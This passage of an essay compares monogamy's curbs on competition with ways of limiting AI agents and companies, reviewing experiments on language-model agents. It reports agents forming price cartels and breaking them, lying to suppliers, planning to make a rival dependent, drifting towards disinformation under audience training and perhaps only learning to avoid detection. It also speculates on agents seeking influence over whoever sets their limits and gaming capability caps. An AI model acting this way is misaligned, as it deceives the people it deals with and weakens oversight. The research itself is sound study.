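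Capping one prize can also shift effort to another. Under monogamy, men still compete for the most desirable wife and for political office. An AI agent that can't get more servers might seek money, or influence over the people who set its limits. This is probably a bigger problem for AI, because agents can easily exchange one resource for another. A limit on servers would do little if an agent could pay another company to do the computing. Designers would have to limit many resources at once, and they might not think of all of them.

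Monogamy can't show us how to limit agents that copy themselves, because men can't do that. An agent limited to ten servers might be able to start 100 copies of itself and use 1,000 servers between them. A limit would have to cover all the copies together, or apply to their owner, and the people enforcing it would have to know which agents were copies. Copies with the same goal may also have no reason to compete with one another. If it doesn't matter to them which copy gets the servers, dividing the servers more equally won't make them seek less power as a group.

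Less competition among agents is not always good for people. Alexander thought that monogamy strengthened nations because men who were not fighting one another could fight outsiders together. AI agents that competed less with one another could similarly act together against people. Suppose an operator rewards agents for reporting others that steal computing time. If the operator shared rewards equally instead, agents would lose that incentive and might find it easier to cooperate against the operator. A designer would want to reduce competition for resources without removing agents' reasons to check one another.

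### A proposed cap on AI companies

Companies that develop AI are rivals too, and some of their leaders have suggested a common limit. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve human control while companies continue to build more capable AI. Its two principles, quoted in a commentary by Downes (2026), are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that companies should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each threshold.

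This proposal would limit how capable a company may make its AI, but an agent within that limit could still gain by taking over servers or avoiding shutdown.

The proposal resembles monogamy in that rivals may accept a restraint together but not alone. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind, and that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". The nobles in Lagerlöf's model likewise gain little if only one of them gives up his extra wives. But monogamy limits what a successful man can gain, while this proposal would limit what companies can build to succeed. The company with the best product under the limit might still win most customers, so companies could compete just as hard in other ways.

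OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a model that predicted better would have a lower score. A few days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed limits based partly on this measure.

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own results. But Kaplan wrote that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage of training that perplexity measures. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned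 that a limit would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the time to find better training methods.

Companies might also game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the deliberately silly example of a company building a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to ordinary words that contain Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. They expect subtler tricks to be harder to detect, so auditors would need to inspect companies' data and training methods.

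Reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, does not measure. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well after the first stage of training. On a general measure of capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as among the best downloadable models overall (95 per cent range 35 to 75). If this holds for the leading companies' models, a cap could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov cautions that it may not hold, particularly once a cap gives companies more reason to look for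 improvements elsewhere.

A cap could also let unused progress build up. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would keep discovering better training methods even if they could not fully use them. Other developers might steal these discoveries, and a company that broke the agreement could quickly reach the level it would have reached without the cap.

The proposal also does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not, as Constantin notes. Downes dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be worth having if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would give people some time and they could improve the rule as they noticed companies gaming it. The medieval Church also gained effective control over marriage gradually, but that took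 centuries.

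## Do incentives and rules change how competing AI agents behave?

In the made-up example, an agent stops taking extra servers once they no longer raise its expected points. Real AI agents are less predictable. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers put language models into simulated markets and games and varied the rewards or the rules. Penalties changed the agents' behavior in some experiments, but in others the agents kept making choices that lost them money.

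### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The table shows the percentage of messages that another model, GPT-4o, flagged after training with the second method.

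| Type of content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

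Nine of the ten figures rose, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking number, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent.

The abstract also reports a 6.3 per cent gain in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. When El and Zou trained Llama only on winning pitches, it beat its untrained version in 56.3 per cent of contests, and misleading claims rose by 5.7 per cent. With the second method, it won 55.9 per cent, and misleading claims rose by 14 per cent. The second method barely helped Qwen win (50.5 per cent) but still made its pitches more misleading, so a higher win rate doesn't explain every increase.

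The training changed the models themselves, so we would expect the new tendencies to remain after the contest ended. The models may have learned only a style of writing that audiences like and that sometimes includes invented details, rather than a desire to win. The main comparison was with the same models before training, so it is unclear how much of the change came from competition and how much any further training on sales pitches would have produced.

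### Vending machines and price cartels

The company Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending machines for a simulated year. In the "arena" version, several agents have machines at the same location and can email one another. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a contest in July between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The agents were paying $1.50 for each drink. Sol suggested that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight.

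Opus then matched the lower price, and Sol asked "management" to fine or disqualify Opus. Management acknowledged every report but never intervened. In this case the lack of enforcement helped customers, because the agents couldn't make one another keep prices high.

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered colluding about 30 times and never did. Opus 5.5 faced different rivals, which may have mattered, but it rejected the idea in its reasoning, so the change probably came more from training than from the situation. It still lied to suppliers. In one run it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices.

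Lying did not seem necessary for success. When each model ran a machine alone, GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, had the highest average balance over six runs, at $15,515. GPT-6 Sol, which lied, came second with $14,428, and Opus 5.5, which also lied, made $9,235. We can't infer from these differences between models what would happen if one model faced a weaker incentive to lie.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports the clearest case of an agent seeking power over a rival. Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It's hard to say whether this plan went beyond what the task required, because the goal in Vending-Bench is to make as much money as possible, and almost any influence over a rival helps with that. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for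 Claude Opus 4.8.

### Warnings and hidden penalties

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, changed the incentives directly. Two agents, both running on DeepSeek-V3.1, set prices for competing products over 300 periods. They saw each other's past prices but could not communicate. Garra measured the result with a collusion index:

(average price − competitive price) ÷ (monopoly price − competitive price)

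The competitive price, about 1.47, is the one at which neither firm can gain by changing only its own price. The monopoly price, about 1.93, gives the two firms the highest combined profit. An average price of 1.73 is about 57% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, which gives an index of 0.57.

Garra tried two versions of the instructions, both of which told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first warned it not to undermine profitability. The second encouraged it to experiment and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales.

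| Intervention | Index, first version | Runs above the competitive price, first version | Index, second version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | −0.17 |
| A warning that the market is monitored | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | −0.04 |
| A penalty for sustained high prices | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | −0.09 |
| A third seller | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | −0.57 |

The penalty grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. Garra did not tell the agents about the penalty, and they saw only their profits after it was deducted. A search of their written plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. Their behavior apparently changed because high prices were no longer profitable, and we have no reason to think their aims changed.

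The third seller set random prices around the old competitive level, and Garra recalculated the benchmarks to allow for it. Adding this seller had the largest effect, but the seller also took customers, so this condition changed the market as well as the incentive.

Changing the instructions lowered the index by 0.74 when there was no intervention, while the penalty lowered it by only 0.49 under the first version of the instructions. A few words about how to pursue profit thus mattered at least as much as what the agents earned. These estimates are rough because each condition had only seven runs. Garra's significance tests also compare the two versions of the instructions, not each intervention with the condition that had no intervention.

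High prices also don't prove that agents are colluding. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that a cartel needs each member to punish undercutting, and that researchers can't tell from prices alone whether an agent would do so. They have to make one agent cut its price and see how the other responds. Otherwise, a penalty may appear to have broken up a cartel when it only pushed two agents that were bad at setting prices towards a better price.

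### A written ban and enforced fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a rule on paper with a rule that carried penalties. Two simulated firms decided how much of two products to make. Left alone, such firms often divide the market, with each dominating one product. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and paired each model with a copy of itself and with each of the others. They ran each of three conditions 90 times:

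| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

In the second condition, the instructions forbade collusion. In the third, a program monitored the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms could earn back their good standing. As with a ban on polygyny, the expected penalty has to be at least as large as the gain to deter collusion, and here the gain is the extra profit from it.

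Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban had little effect on average, and two GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it (3.60 versus 2.93 on a scale from 0 to 4). These results are the best evidence in these experiments that enforcement can matter more than a stated rule.

The study has two weaknesses. The program penalised firms for specialising and for dominating a product, and the researchers used the same two measures to score collusion. Firms could have learned to stay under the thresholds without competing any harder, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge. The agents facing penalties also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover, while the agents under the written ban got only a fixed text, so some of the difference may be due to better information.

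The agents kept breaking the rule. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, almost five per run. Some of these may have been false alarms, but so many fines strongly suggest that the agents hadn't adopted the ban as one of their own aims. The researchers don't claim they had. They designed the penalties to work even on firms that care only about profit and would collude if nobody stopped them.

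### When the agents do the punishing

People often sustain cooperation by punishing one another, without an outside authority. In a standard public goods game, four players each get 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a pot that benefits everyone. Some versions also let players pay to punish others. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that this option raises people's contributions by about 12 tokens in the last of ten rounds. Among language models of several sizes, contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Some agents punished whoever had contributed most. Being punished in one round did not make an agent noticeably more likely to punish in the next.

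In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let seven copies of a model choose each round between a group with rewards and punishments and a group without them. Each token contributed to a group's pot grew to 1.6 tokens, which the group's members shared equally. With all seven in one group, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed, so it earned the most by giving nothing, although everyone would be better off if they all gave.

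Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment (18.3). OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, contributed 5.4. On its medium setting, o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions but contributed only 11.1 tokens, so choosing sanctions did not guarantee cooperation. Because the agents picked their own groups, the results can't show how much the sanctions changed the agents' behaviour. The models are also old now. More recently, *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) summarised work in which most groups of agents used up a renewable resource, and concluded that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation.

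Agents may keep behaving badly even when a penalty makes it unprofitable. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents earned points by choosing content to post, and some harmful posts were removed. After a removal, agents chose harmful content 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 34.5 per cent after a round without one. The removals may not have caused this difference, because agents that often post harmful content also have more posts removed. When ten agents competed in a tournament, nine would have scored higher without their harmful choices. The two agents that chose harmful content most often, both Gemma models, finished last.

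That is a problem for any plan to restrain agents by changing what they gain. A cap or a fine works through incentives only if an agent changes its choices when they stop benefiting it. DeepSeek's pricing agents seem to have done so over hundreds of periods, but many of the agents in the tournament did not.

### If enforcement stopped

A rule that changes only conduct should lose its effect when nobody enforces it. Garra and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept their penalties in place throughout each run, so their results don't show whether the agents would have gone back to high prices or a divided market once the penalties ended.

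The closest test is in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), where ten simulated agents harvested a shared resource. When the researchers switched off punishment at step 15, cooperation collapsed and the agents used up the resource faster. But these agents followed simple rules the researchers wrote, and were not language models. The result mostly confirms that the simulation reproduces a pattern already known from people.

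Language models might behave differently. The firms in the market experiment kept written notes from round to round, so an agent that had noted "make both products" might have kept making both after the fines ended. If it had also noted that the fines were the only reason to do so, it might have stopped. Researchers could test this cheaply by switching off the fines halfway through each run, telling the agents in some runs and not in others.

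Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also suggest training agents on warnings and fines. If that worked, it could change the agents themselves, and the effect might last after enforcement ends. El and Zou's results are a reason for caution, because their models learned more from the audience's choices than anyone intended. Agents trained on fines could learn to avoid collusion, or only to avoid being detected.

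### Simulated money and real money

Some effects found in simulations also appear with real people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), about the same rate as the simulated audience. This supports the finding that training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't measure how often a company's sales agent would mislead customers who could sue.

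There is little evidence from real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) explains that firms began using language models to set prices too recently for large-scale public data to exist. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents start real businesses and compete to make the most profit. The 15 businesses on its page had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. Because these agents earned so little, their behavior is weak evidence of how successful agents would use their power.

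The games also limit what an agent can do. Firms in the market experiment could choose only how much to produce, so they could not hide output from the program that fined them or pressure whoever ran it. These experiments are most informative about agents that cannot escape a rule, and much less informative about agents with real money and outside contacts.

### Nobody has varied how unequal the prizes are

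The lesson from marriage is that agents should compete less harmfully when the winner gains less. To test this, researchers would have to keep the total prize the same and change how they divide it, which none of these experiments does. El and Zou's contest was nearly winner-takes-all because they trained the model only on the preferred message, but they did not compare it with a more equal contest.

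*neuralFOMO* (2025) tested for something like envy by having eight models choose between ways of dividing points with another agent. Depending on the version, the gap between the two agents stayed the same, grew or shrank as the payoffs rose. The study therefore varied inequality, but the agents did not win points by beating anyone. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a game where agents compete to become managers, partly through elections, and researchers can change how visible punishments are. A version that also varied how much managers earn would be closer to the question about marriage.

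Other studies look at agents that are losing, much as Henrich and colleagues looked at fund managers and players who had fallen behind. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated businesses, many of which went bankrupt. They report that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses, and that the available ways to escape financial trouble were often harmful. This suggests that guaranteeing agents enough resources might help, although the experiment varied financial distress, not the size of the top prize.

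In a simple, direct test, four AI agents could each run a vending machine and compete for $4,000 in prizes. In one version, the winner would take the full amount. In the other, the prizes would be $1,300, $1,100, $900 and $700. If the lesson from monogamy carries over to AI agents, those in the second version should lie less to suppliers and try less to control their rivals.

More equal prizes might also make cartels among the agents more stable. Sol broke the $2.15 agreement to get ahead of its competitors, and it would have had less reason to if the prizes had been more equal. A researcher would therefore have to count harm to customers separately from harm to rivals, because more equal prizes could increase the first and reduce the second.
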